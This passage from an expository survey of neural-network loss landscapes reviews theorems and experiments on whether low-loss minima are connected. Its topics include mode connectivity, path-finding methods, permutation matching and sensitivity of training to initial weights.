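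Nguyen's general theorem on disconnected minima covers networks that can fit the data exactly and have one hidden layer of at most N units. It also requires as many training examples with linearly independent targets as there are hidden units, so the network needs at least as many outputs as hidden units. The theorem therefore applies to a network with ten output classes only if it has at most ten hidden units. If such a network has one hidden layer and 50,000 training images, neither of Nguyen's theorems covers hidden layers of 11 to 50,000 units.

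### The staircase of connectivity

Weight decay, a common part of training, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which removes some of the freedom minimizers otherwise have. Rescaling weights between layers still leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged, but among these rescalings the penalty is smallest only when each unit's incoming and outgoing weights have equal norm, |wᵢ| = |vᵢ|.

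*Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) studies how the set of optimal weights changes as a one-hidden-layer ReLU network gets wider. It groups hidden units by activation pattern, the set of training examples on which a unit is active. Within one pattern, a ReLU unit is linear in its incoming weights. There are finitely many patterns, so one can rewrite a sufficiently wide network's training problem as a convex problem with one vector for each combination of pattern and output-weight sign.

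When the loss is strictly convex in the outputs, all optimal networks give the same outputs on the training examples, and each pattern and sign has at most one optimal direction for the incoming weights. Solutions can differ only in how much of each direction they use. The possible amounts form a polytope, a convex region with flat faces, which is always connected. But a network with m units can use at most m directions, so it reaches only part of the polytope, and that part may be disconnected.

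Two critical widths determine the steps of the staircase. The first, m*, is the number of units in the smallest optimal network. The second, M*, is the largest number of units in any optimal network whose units have linearly independent outputs on the training examples.

| Width m | Optimal weights |
|---|---|
| m = m* | Finitely many isolated points |
| m ≥ m* + 1 | Paths join at least some solutions |
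| m = M* | Not connected, with at least one isolated point |
| m ≥ M* + 1 | No isolated points; every solution connects to its own reorderings |
| m ≥ m* + M* or m ≥ N + 1 | One connected set |

Kim and colleagues illustrate this with two training examples, x = −√3 and x = √3, both with target 1. Each unit computes v·max(0, ax + b). The loss is half the sum of the squared errors plus 0.05 times the sum of all squared weights, including the biases b.

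**With one unit**, the only solution has a = 0 and b = v = √0.95. It outputs 0.95 for every input, with a loss of 0.0975. The output is below the target because larger weights would increase the penalty more than they would reduce the error.

With two units, the constant unit can split in two, with b and v both equal to √0.95 cos φ for one unit and √0.95 sin φ for the other. As φ runs from 0° to 90°, these solutions form a curve from a network that uses only the first unit to one that uses only the second. Another solution gives each training example its own unit. It has the same loss because it also outputs 0.95 at both examples, but its output falls to 0.475 between them. This solution and the copy with its units swapped are both isolated.

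With three units, the network can contain both the constant unit and the other pair. Weight can shift gradually between them without changing the loss, so all the solutions form one connected set. Here m* = 1 and M* = 2, so m* + M* = N + 1 = 3.

The solutions in this connected set generalize differently. At x = 0, their outputs range from 0.475 to 0.95. At x = 10, the constant solution still outputs 0.95, while the solution with one unit per example outputs about 4.35. One minimum under the low-loss definition can therefore contain networks that make very different predictions away from the training data, and we cannot tell from its total volume how much of it each kind occupies.

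Kim and colleagues prove that with N + 1 or more units, the low-loss set of the penalized loss is connected at every threshold. Unlike Nguyen's theorem for N + 1 units, their result covers plain ReLU, but only for networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They also prove that any starting weights can be joined to any global minimum by a path along which the loss never increases. In their experiments on the toy problem, however, some gradient descent runs with three units got stuck above the minimum loss, though this happened less often with five units.

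With one-dimensional inputs and no biases, the staircase has fewer steps. Eshima and Yamada (2026) calculate the minimizers of squared loss for this case in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*. A unit with a positive incoming weight responds only to positive inputs, and one with a negative incoming weight only to negative inputs, so the network has to fit two slopes, one on each side of 0. With two units, either unit can fit the positive side while the other fits the negative side, which gives two separate sets of minimizers. With three or more, a spare unit allows the others to swap sides, and the minimizers form one connected set.

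Adding weight decay can make a minimum much smaller, but it does not change the number of minima unless the penalty is strong enough to remove one or both slopes. With two units, each of the two connected sets shrinks to a single point. With three or more, the set stays connected, but in wide networks it becomes bounded and its dimension falls from 2m − 2 to m − 2.

### Symmetries that separate or connect minimizers

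The sign of a determinant also explains why the minimizers of two-layer linear networks whose layers all have the same width form two separate sets. The same argument works for l layers if the data matrices are invertible. An exact fit then fixes the product of the l weight matrices, so we can choose any l − 1 of them freely, as long as they are invertible, and these determine the last one. Each free matrix has a positive or negative determinant, and no continuous path through invertible matrices changes its sign. Zhao and colleagues use this to count 2^(l−1) connected components, or 512 for ten layers, regardless of width.

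One more unit in each hidden layer removes this division. Freeman and Bruna prove that the low-loss set of a linear network is connected at every threshold if each hidden layer has more units than the smaller of the input and output layers. This condition depends only on the layer widths, not on the number of training examples.

A skip connection, which carries a layer's input past one or more layers and adds it to their output, can also reduce the number of components. Zhao and colleagues show this for three layers with one weight each. Without the skip connection, an exact fit requires

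w₃w₂w₁ = 1.

This determines w₃ for every pair (w₁, w₂) in which neither weight is 0. The two axes divide the plane of such pairs into four quadrants, so there are four components. With a skip connection past the first two layers, the condition becomes

w₃(w₂w₁ + 1) = 1.

Now w₃ exists for every pair except those with w₁w₂ = −1. This hyperbola divides the plane into a middle region, which includes both axes, and one region beyond each branch. The set has three components because two of the former quadrants now belong to the middle region.

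Reordering hidden units is also a symmetry, but it is discrete, so it moves a network to another minimizer without providing a path there. Zhao and colleagues prove that in their linear networks with at least two units per layer, any two minimizers lie in the same component once one network's hidden units are suitably reordered. Reordering therefore maps any of the ten-layer network's 512 components onto any other.

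In nonlinear networks, reordering units can produce many more copies. Freeman and Bruna note that if a ReLU network of the same size generates the targets, its reordered versions all have zero loss, but no path of zero loss connects them. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 orderings. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) describes a theorem by Simsek and colleagues that adding one unit to each layer connects such separate minima into a single continuous set. Kim and colleagues note that the theorem assumes the original minimizer is unique apart from reorderings, an assumption that does not hold for their regularized problem.

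Two minimizers in the same component can still have a very high barrier along the straight line between them. In the linear network with one hidden unit, the points (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) lie on the same branch of minimizers, but the loss at their midpoint, (5.05, 5.05), is about 300. Zhao and colleagues prove that this barrier can be arbitrarily high whenever rescaling two adjacent layers leaves the function unchanged. A high barrier on the straight line is therefore not evidence that two solutions lie in different low-loss pieces.

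### Bad valleys at any width

The theorems for N or N + 1 units depend on a finite training set. If the loss is instead the expected error over a continuous distribution of inputs, no fixed width is enough for every task. Venturi and colleagues prove this for ReLU or sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and at least two inputs. They show that for any width and any number M, some data distribution creates a bad valley, which is an open region of weight space where the loss stays at least M above the best value found elsewhere. Every path from this region to a global minimum must also climb at least M above the region's lowest loss.

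Because the region is open, it has positive volume, so random starting weights can fall inside it. Gradient flow that starts deep enough in such a valley never leaves it. Here, separate low-loss pieces also imply separate basins of attraction.

The proof relies on the dimension of the space of functions that the hidden units can generate. On N training examples, any function is a list of N numbers, so this dimension is at most N, and N units can span the whole space. On a continuous distribution, the dimension is infinite unless the activation function is a polynomial, so no finite number of non-polynomial units can span the space. Squaring is a polynomial, so units that square their weighted sum generate a finite-dimensional space even on a continuous distribution. For networks of these units with d inputs, a single output and squared loss, Venturi and colleagues show that there are no bad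 valleys with 2d + 1 units, and that bad valleys can exist with d − 1 or fewer.

These are worst cases, with data chosen to make networks of a particular width fail. Venturi and colleagues also prove that, for ReLU networks with random incoming weights, changing only the output weights is enough, with high probability, to follow a downhill path from the starting point to a loss close to the best possible. If the function to be learned is sufficiently regular, the remaining excess loss is roughly inversely proportional to the width. This rate is much faster than Freeman and Bruna's m^(−1/d), but it applies to a weaker property, because the path leads to some low-loss network and doesn't connect two given solutions.

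### Existence of a path and the behaviour of training

A connected low-loss set can have extremely narrow passages. In 1,000 dimensions, a tube one tenth as wide as the two regions it joins has a cross-section 10^999 times smaller than theirs, but the set is still connected. None of the theorems gives a minimum width for such passages, so they cannot show whether the volume of a piece is spread evenly or concentrated in a few large regions.

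The paths in these proofs are also not ones that training would follow. Nguyen's path has long stretches of constant loss, but gradient flow moves only when it lowers the loss. For a ReLU unit without a bias, gradient flow on the unpenalized loss also conserves vᵢ² − |wᵢ|², just as it conserved a² − b² in the linear network. If this value is positive, vᵢ can never reach 0, so gradient flow cannot make the unit idle, a step that both Freeman and Bruna's and Nguyen's constructions rely on. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* cites work by Nurisso, Leroy and Vaccarino that identifies disconnected components of the sets to which these quantities confine gradient flow.

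Training can also stop too early in a landscape without bad valleys. Sun and colleagues report that sigmoid networks of any width can have local minima with higher loss than the global minimum, given at least three different one-dimensional inputs and suitable targets. Once the width reaches N, any such minimum lies on a flat shelf rather than at the bottom of a closed valley, and a path of constant loss leads from it to an edge where the loss can decrease again. Gradient flow that comes to rest on the shelf stays there because the gradient is zero.

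The theorems above do not cover most practical networks. Hidden layers usually have far fewer units than there are training examples, and none of the theorems applies to nonlinear networks of that shape with ordinary data. To find out whether two such trained networks lie in the same low-loss piece, researchers have to search for a low-loss path between them.

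## Searches for low-loss paths between trained networks

A path search looks for a path between two trained networks along which the loss stays low. If the highest loss on the path is c, the two networks lie in the same low-loss piece at threshold c and at every higher threshold. A failed search doesn't prove that the networks lie in separate pieces, because the method may have missed a better path. Proving that requires an argument about every possible path, such as the one about the sign of a determinant for two leaky ReLU units.

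Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) note in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* that joining a path from network A to network B with one from B to C gives a path from A to C, whose highest loss is the higher of the two paths' maxima. Nine paths from one network to nine others therefore give an upper bound on the barrier for each of the 45 pairs among the ten networks.

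Besides proving their theorem, Freeman and Bruna searched for low-loss paths made of straight segments. Their method worked for a small network trained on handwritten digits and for a network that predicts the next word. On CIFAR-10, however, it struggled to keep test accuracy at even 80% along the path, according to *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018). Garipov's and Draxler's groups then independently found low-loss paths between much better image networks.

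### Training a curve

Garipov and colleagues treat the path itself as something to train. They fix its ends at two trained networks θ₁ and θ₂ and give it one movable control point w, which is a full set of weights. One choice of path is the quadratic Bezier curve

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)w + t²θ₂,

where t runs from 0 to 1. Another is a chain of two straight segments that meet at w. The aim is to make the average loss over t as small as possible. The search starts with w halfway between the two networks and repeats three steps:

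1. Draw a random t between 0 and 1 and compute the weights φ(t).
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at those weights on a batch of training examples.
3. Multiply this gradient by 2t(1 − t), which is how far φ(t) moves per unit of movement in w, and take a step of SGD on w.

Each pass through the data takes at most about 50% longer than in ordinary training. A path with a low average loss could still have a narrow peak, so Garipov and colleagues evaluated the loss at 121 points along each path. The table gives the highest training loss they found, including the weight-decay penalty. VGG-16 is a convolutional image network, and the ResNets are deeper networks with skip connections. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

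| Network and data | End networks | Straight line | Bezier curve | Two segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.94 | 0.141 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 | 0.109 |

Assigning equal probability to every class gives a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. The straight lines therefore pass through networks whose loss is worse than that of uniform guessing, while the curves stay close to the loss at their ends. The next-word network's test perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, was 79 at the ends and rose to 616 on the straight line but only to 84 on the curve.

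The curves also pass through networks that compute different functions. On CIFAR-100, Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one end network with those of a network 40% of the way along the curve. The test error was as low as when they averaged the two end networks. Rescaling weights between layers could not explain this result, because it leaves predictions unchanged. More than one low-loss curve can also join the same two networks. Two searches between a pair of VGG-16 networks 50 units apart found curves whose bends were 29.6 units apart.

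The two networks joined by a path need not have been trained the same way. In *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) trained a reference VGG-16 and six variants on CIFAR-10. The variants included one with batches of 4,000 examples instead of 100, one with the Adam optimizer instead of SGD, one with a hundredth of the weight decay, and one with more widely spread starting weights. Within a few passes through the data, curve training found a path from each variant to the reference network along which validation accuracy stayed almost as high as at the ends.

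In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models and measured the training error along curves between them. They found barriers when the networks were narrow or many of the training labels were random. But their curves had only one movable control point, so a more flexible path might have avoided some of these barriers.

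### The nudged elastic band

Draxler and colleagues took their method from chemistry, where researchers use it to find the easiest route from one arrangement of atoms to another. It aims directly at the path with the lowest maximum loss, and works on a chain of networks rather than a formula for a curve:

1. Place several networks at equal distances along the straight line between the two ends.
2. At each of them, compute the direction of steepest descent and remove the part that points along the chain. Move the network in the remaining direction.
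3. Space the networks evenly along the chain again.
4. Every 1,000 or 2,000 steps, measure the loss between neighbours and insert a new network wherever it is much higher than a straight-line estimate.

Without the removal in step 2, the networks would slide along the chain towards its two ends and leave its highest part empty. Joining them with stiff springs would prevent this, but the springs would also straighten the chain, pulling it across regions of high loss. When the chain settles, the gradient at its highest point is zero. The loss there is an upper bound on the height of the lowest pass between the two networks.

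The method can settle on a needlessly high route. Draxler and colleagues therefore trained ten networks of each type, connected one of them to the other nine, and repeatedly tried to replace the worst path with a detour through other networks. They report these average training losses:

| Network and data | At the minima | Highest on the path |
|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer (12 channels), CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
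| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.0022 | 0.0141 |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 |

Whether these paths have "essentially no barriers" depends on the loss threshold. On CIFAR-100, the loss on the paths between ResNet-56 networks rises to about 0.3. This is far below the 4.6 of an untrained network but well above the roughly 0.04 of the networks at the ends. The paths therefore connect the networks at a threshold of about 0.3, but at 0.1 they don't show whether the networks lie in one connected component or ten. Draxler and colleagues conjecture that all weights with a loss below some low threshold form a single connected component.

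A chain of points also proves a connection only if the loss stays low between the points. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) describes a network with 136 weights in which the points on a nudged elastic band had low loss, but points interpolated between them had much higher loss because the valleys were sharp and curved. Draxler and colleagues guarded against this by checking the loss at nine positions between each pair of neighbouring points.

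### Connected regions with ten dimensions

A path is one-dimensional, so the loss could be low along it but high all around it. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, looked for larger connecting regions built from simplexes, which generalize triangles and tetrahedra to any number of dimensions. Two trained networks, w₀ and w₁, each form a simplex with a shared set of connecting points, which are also full sets of weights. With one connecting point, this is the two-segment chain again. With three, each trained network is a corner of a tetrahedron, and the two tetrahedra share a triangular face.

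They train the connecting points one at a time. At each step they draw five random networks from the simplexes and minimize

average loss of the five networks − λ log(volume of the simplexes),

where λ is a small positive number. The second term pushes the new point away from the others. Without it, the point could settle among the existing ones and add no new dimension.

For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the volume had a maximum of about 10⁵, stayed large with up to ten connecting points, and fell to about 10⁻⁴ when the eleventh was added. Benton and colleagues conclude that the low-loss region connecting the two networks has at least ten dimensions. As a check, they drew 25 networks from each set of simplexes, and all of them classified more than 98% of the training examples correctly. A sample of this size can miss small regions of lower accuracy. If 11% of the volume fell below 98%, all 25 networks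 would still pass about one time in twenty.

Ten is the dimension of the largest flat-sided shape that their method could fit. The low-loss set itself has as many dimensions as the network has weights. The loss is continuous, so every network with a loss below c has a small ball of other low-loss networks around it. A ten-dimensional shape has zero volume in a space of millions of dimensions, and its size does not determine the volume of the low-loss piece that contains it.

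### Moving a network one layer at a time

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Loss Space in Neural Networks is Continuous and Fully Connected*, avoid the straight line from the start. Their method walks one trained network towards another in small steps and repairs the loss after each step:

1. Move the weights a small distance towards the destination. For ResNet18 this is at most a thousandth of the remaining distance.
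2. Rescale each layer so that its weights have the same variance as before.
3. Train for a few steps of SGD until the loss is low again. For ResNet18 the limit is 0.04, or 200 training steps if the loss does not get there.
4. Rescale the layers once more and repeat.

The rescaling is necessary because mixing unrelated networks shrinks the weights. The weights of two independently trained networks are almost perpendicular, and the midpoint between two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 71% as long as either. Networks trained with the same settings have nearly the same variance in each layer, so the walk can still reach its destination with the variance held fixed.

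For LeNet5, a small network for handwritten digits, Tian and colleagues could move all layers towards the destination together. For ResNet18, this left a barrier near the midpoint, which they avoided by moving the layers in stages. They began with all layers, then moved only the first and last, added the blocks in between one by one, and finished with all layers again. The whole walk took 35,000 rounds.

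The first version of the paper covers LeNet5, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and a compact transformer (a network built around attention layers) on CIFAR-10. Tian and colleagues repeated the search with 200, 40 and 10 pairs of networks, and report that the training loss stayed below 0.1 throughout. The test loss rose along the ResNet18 paths, so here too one low-loss piece contains networks that generalize differently.

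When Tian and colleagues searched for paths between ResNet18 networks trained with Adam, the loss gradually rose during the walk, which they attribute to sharp minima. They avoided this by training the end networks with other settings. For VGG-16 without normalization layers, the variances differed from run to run, so the search also needed a second algorithm, which moves a network towards the origin while training keeps its loss low.

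The search also takes a lot of computation. For ResNet18, it used the equivalent of 3,584 to 35,840 passes through the training data, compared with 30 to train one of the end networks.

These results support a narrower claim than the first version's conclusion that the low-loss set is a single connected region. If 40 randomly chosen pairs all connect, we can be 95% confident that at least 93% of such pairs do. At least 93% of the networks must then lie in one low-loss piece, because the share of connected pairs can't exceed the share of networks in the largest piece. For the ten transformer pairs, the same calculation gives only 74%. These figures apply only to networks from one training procedure. The low-loss set also contains weights that this procedure never reaches, and we can't tell from any sample of its results whether those weights belong to the same piece.

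The 2026 version has a more modest title, *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, and presents the single connected region only as a hypothesis. Tian and colleagues also add evidence from seven more architectures, including DenseNet, EfficientNet and MobileNet, and from two more datasets, although they ran many of the new searches on those datasets only once.

Tian and colleagues also reran the older methods, with poor results. Using the settings supplied with the nudged elastic band code, they connected ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 in four runs, and the highest losses on the paths ranged from 0.52 to 1.65. Draxler and colleagues reported an average of 0.032 for the same type of network. Part of the difference may be because Draxler and colleagues replaced bad paths with detours, while Tian and colleagues report single runs.

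The published curve-training script gives every run the same random seed by default, so two runs start from identical weights. Tian and colleagues found that two VGG-16 networks trained this way stayed similar, with cosine similarities of 0.45 to 0.98 between corresponding layers. When they changed the seed, the similarities fell to nearly zero, and the loss along the trained curve between the networks rose above 1.15. They conclude that curve training cannot connect truly independent networks.

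That conclusion goes too far, because one failed search does not show that the method always fails. The original paper also states that its networks had different random initializations and that its experiments used TensorFlow, whereas the script Tian and colleagues examined uses PyTorch. Still, anyone who ran the script with its default seed was connecting related networks, which is an easier task.

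### The straight line as a definition of a basin

Many researchers use a stricter test, linear mode connectivity, which requires low loss along the straight line between two networks. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) notes that researchers widely take a successful test to mean that both networks are in the same basin. If the loss along the line stays below c, the networks are in the same low-loss piece at that threshold, but as the earlier examples showed, they may still lie in different attraction basins. A barrier on the line does not prove that the networks are in separate pieces.

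As a definition of a basin, the test has another problem, which the two-unit linear network with loss ½(a·b − 1)² makes visible. Consider three of its minimizers:

- P, with a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 0)
- Q, with a = (0, 1) and b = (0, 1)
- R, with a = (2, 1) and b = (0, 1)

The loss is zero everywhere on the straight line between two minimizers (a, b) and (a′, b′) exactly when a·b′ + a′·b = 2. This holds for P and R and for Q and R. For P and Q the sum is 0, and the loss at their midpoint is 1/8. At any threshold below 1/8, P and R would be in the same basin, and so would R and Q, but P and Q would be in different basins. The test compares pairs of networks and does not divide weight space into regions whose volume we could measure.

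### Matching hidden units

Independently trained networks usually fail the test. One reason is that their hidden units are in different orders. P and Q above are the same network with its two units swapped, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated units. According to *BUMP* (2026), Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that this difference in order is the main obstacle, and that the straight line between two SGD solutions should have low loss if we suitably reorder the units of one network.

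Ainsworth and colleagues tested this in 2023 with a family of matching algorithms called Git Re-Basin. One of them compares the weights of every hidden unit in network A with those of every unit in network B, picks the pairing with the greatest total similarity, and reorders B's units to match. Reordering one layer of a deep network changes the weights leading into the next, so the algorithm goes through the layers repeatedly until no pairing changes.

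*BUMP* describes the success as limited to networks that were 16 to 32 times wider than the standard version and used layer normalization, which rescales the activations within a layer. Jordan and colleagues later extended it to networks without normalization and to networks with batch normalization, which rescales each unit's output using its mean and variance over a batch of examples.

Even when matching works, it connects A to a reordered copy of B, not to B itself. In the two-unit linear network, P and its reordered copy Q belong to one connected set of minimizers, but in the leaky ReLU network with two units and two training examples, the reordered copy of a minimizer lies in a separate set. Finding a low-loss line after matching does not show which case holds.

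Reordering a network's units changes neither the loss nor the probability of the starting weights, and gradient flow works the same way for every order. All reordered copies of a region therefore have the same volume under both definitions. If the conjecture is right, two independently trained networks may well lie in copies of the same region, in which case neither minimum would be larger than the other.

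That would require a single reordering of each network's units that works for all networks at once. Matching the networks in pairs doesn't guarantee this, because if we match A to B, B to C and C back to A, a unit may not return to its original position. The alignment method in *Model Merging* prevents this by giving all networks a common order. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) describes a related proposal, simultaneous linear connectivity, in which one network connects linearly to several others.

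Two other findings bear on the conjecture. One group removed the symmetry by fixing some of each unit's weights in advance, so that no two units were interchangeable. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* reports that these networks connected linearly without any matching, as we would expect if the order of units caused the barrier. It also reports that ordinary networks tend to connect without matching as they get wider. The proposed explanation is that wide layers in two networks respond to largely separate directions in their inputs, so averaging the weights produces a network that contains both and behaves like an ensemble. If so, a low-loss straight line between two networks does not mean that they have learned the same units in different orders.

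Two transformers can compute the same function even when no reordering of their units makes their weights match. An attention layer uses the product (Qx)·(Ky) to compute how strongly two positions interact, where Q and K are weight matrices and x and y are the activations at the two positions. For any invertible matrix M, replacing Q with MQ and K with (Mᵀ)⁻¹K leaves this product, and therefore the transformer's function, unchanged.

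Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, align networks using permutations, semi-permutations, orthogonal transformations and general invertible maps. They found the first straight lines with low or zero barriers between independently trained Vision Transformers, and between independently trained copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* notes that vision models seem easier to align than language models.

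Some of these transformations also connect the original networks. If M has a positive determinant, we can gradually change the identity matrix into M without passing through a singular matrix. The network computes the same function throughout, so this alignment step, unlike a reordering, is itself a path of constant loss.

### One centre for several solutions

Lin, Li and Wu (2024), in *Exploring Neural Network Landscapes*, connect networks without reordering their neurons. They look for a centre, a low-loss network joined by a straight low-loss line to each of several trained networks. R in the linear example is such a centre for P and Q. To find one for larger networks, they use a version of curve training. At each step they pick one of the trained networks and three random points on the line from the current centre to it, then move the centre to reduce the loss at those points.

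They trained five networks for each of four combinations of architecture and dataset. The table shows the highest training loss along the path between two networks, averaged over the ten pairs in each combination.

| Network and data | Straight line | Through the centre |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, handwritten digits | 16.91 | 0.00003 |
| Three-layer network, handwritten digits | 1.25 | 0.0011 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.21 | 0.0050 |
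| ResNet34, CIFAR-10 | 3.28 | 0.010 |

A path through the centre consists of two segments, as in Garipov and colleagues' experiments. The VGG-16 result on CIFAR-10 is therefore evidence that training such a path can connect independently trained networks.

When Lin and colleagues also penalized distance, they connected two VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 by a two-segment path only 5.1% longer than the straight line. A path of that length can bend away from the line by at most 16% of the distance between the two networks. For the three-layer network on handwritten digits, the path was 0.3% longer, which limits the bend to 4%. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that the landscape is close to convex in a certain sense, although a convex landscape would have no barrier along the straight line.

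Finding a common centre for five networks does not show that the low-loss set is star-shaped, which would require one central point to connect by a straight line within the set to every other point. Lin and colleagues' theorems also concern finite sets of solutions. For linear networks with L layers, almost any r minimizers have a common centre if every hidden layer has more than 1 + r(L − 1) units.

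For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, their theorem covers data generated by a smaller network with M units whose weight vectors are perpendicular. Each unit of a minimizer either copies one of these M original units, up to scale, or is switched off. A straight line between two minimizers has zero loss only if no unit copies different originals at its two ends. For each original, the centre therefore needs a unit that either copies that original or is switched off in each of the k minimizers. Such units become rarer as k grows, and the width that guarantees a centre with high probability is proportional to Mᵏ. With M = 4, going from two minimizers to five raises this factor from 16 to 1,024.

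Some pairs of minimizers have no common centre, however wide the network is. In the linear network, let one minimizer have a and b both equal to (1, 0, …, 0), and the other have both equal to (−1, 0, …, 0). The first entries of a and b at a common centre would have to add up to 2 for the line to the first minimizer and to −2 for the line to the second. Lin and colleagues use this pair as their counterexample. Their theorem shows that three segments are enough to connect the pair in a network with four hidden units.

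### Listing the minima of small networks

Wales and colleagues try to list the minima of a landscape and the transition states between them, rather than look for a path between two given networks. A transition state is a saddle from which the landscape curves downward in exactly one direction. *Perspective* (2017), an article on energy landscapes for machine learning, applies the method to neural networks by treating the loss as the energy and the weights as the positions of the atoms.

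*The double-funnel energy landscape of the 38-atom Lennard-Jones cluster* explains how to find the passes in a physical system. Starting from a known minimum, the search climbs along one direction while moving downhill in all others until the gradient is zero. The search then follows the path of steepest descent both ways from that point. The pass connects the two minima where these paths end, and any new minimum becomes a starting point for further searches.

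The minima and passes determine the disconnectivity graph, the tree of merging groups described earlier. *Energy Landscape of a Model Protein* builds one from 500 minima and 636 transition states and calls each group a superbasin. These groups combine the two definitions of a minimum, because steepest descent assigns points to minima and the energy threshold joins minima into groups.

The method does find separate minima in small neural networks. Draxler and colleagues summarize a 2016 study by Ballard, Wales and others that found high barriers in a network with three hidden units. The barriers disappeared when Ballard's group added more units. The group also found no significant barriers for a network with one hidden layer trained on handwritten digits with weight decay. However, this network misclassified 14.8% of the digits, compared with 12% for a simple linear classifier.

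These results fit with the theorems, in which a spare hidden unit creates a path between minimizers, and with the barriers that Yang and colleagues found in narrow networks. Like a path search, a list of passes gives only an upper bound on the barrier, because the search may have missed a pass lower than any on the list. The evidence for separate minima in a three-unit network is still stronger than a single failed path search, because the space is small enough to explore thoroughly. A complete list is infeasible for networks with millions of weights.

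## Experiments on which solution training reaches

A low-loss path between two trained networks shows that they lie in the same connected low-loss set, but not which starting weights lead to each of them. To study basins of attraction, researchers train a network several times, with small changes to the weights or the random order of the data, and compare where the runs end.

### Splitting a run in two

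Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested how early in training the noise of SGD stops affecting the outcome:

1. Train a network for k steps and copy it.
2. Train both copies to the end with different noise, meaning a different order of the training examples and different random alterations of the images.
3. Measure the share of misclassified images at 30 evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two final networks.

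The barrier is the highest error on the line minus the average of the errors at its two ends. The network at step k counts as stable if the barrier is below 2 percentage points.

With k = 0, the copies share the same starting weights and differ only in noise. Only LeNet, the small network for handwritten digits, was stable from the start. For the other networks, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. As k increased, the barrier shrank, and every network became stable well before the end of training. The table gives the results for test error. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs.

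| Network and data | Stable from | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | Start | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Pass 28 through the data | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Pass 18 through the data | 20% |

Stability came later for training error on ImageNet, and Inception-v3 did not reach it at any step tested. This matters because low-loss pieces depend on the training data.

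A later split also leaves the copies less time to separate. To check whether this explained the result, Frankle and colleagues reset the learning rate schedule after the split and trained both copies for the full number of steps. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16 the barriers were the same as before, so they depend on the state of the network at step k rather than on the remaining training time.

A barrier at k = 0 shows that the starting weights alone do not determine which linearly connected region a run reaches. The two results may still lie in the same low-loss piece, and Frankle and colleagues expect curved low-loss paths between all of their networks. Two runs can also reach different weights without a barrier between them.

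The separated solutions of full-sized networks are about equally accurate, but unstable pruned networks are less accurate than stable ones. Frankle and colleagues trained networks, deleted their smallest weights, reset the remaining weights to their values at an earlier step k and trained again. A ResNet-20 that kept 16.8% of its weights lost 3.2 percentage points of accuracy when they reset those weights to their initial values. Heavily pruned networks reached full accuracy only when they were stable, and the larger ones were stable only when their weights were reset to values from some way into training.

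### Tiny changes at the start

In the split-run design, the copies receive different noise at every step, so a barrier could come from many small disturbances adding up. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) instead changed the weights of one copy once, then trained both with identical noise. Without this change, the two copies ended with exactly the same weights.

The size of a change is measured as a percentage of the typical length of the initial weight vector. Some changes followed the gradient on a random batch of examples, like one extra training step. Others added random noise with the same spread in each layer as the initial weights.

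For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, changing the initial weights by 0.01% led to large barriers in training loss between the networks trained with and without the change. Applying this change to only one weight, about one in a million, still produced a barrier. A change to one weight is smaller than the random variation that computing hardware introduces into ordinary training.

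The sensitivity fell quickly. After 0.5% of training (125 steps), the same changes produced much smaller barriers. Halfway through training, only very large changes, of about 10%, still produced barriers. The direction of the change made little difference early on but mattered later.

Reordering the hidden units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barriers. The copies' activations also differed in later layers, and they differed more when the barrier was higher. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies probably learned different functions, although they cannot rule out that a better matching method would remove the barriers.

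Training was less sensitive when the learning rate rose more gradually at the start and when the network was wider with fewer layers, but even combining these settings did not eliminate the barriers caused by changes at initialization. The paper contradicts itself on batch size and weight decay. Its main text reports that larger batches reduce sensitivity and weight decay increases it, while an appendix reports the opposite for both.

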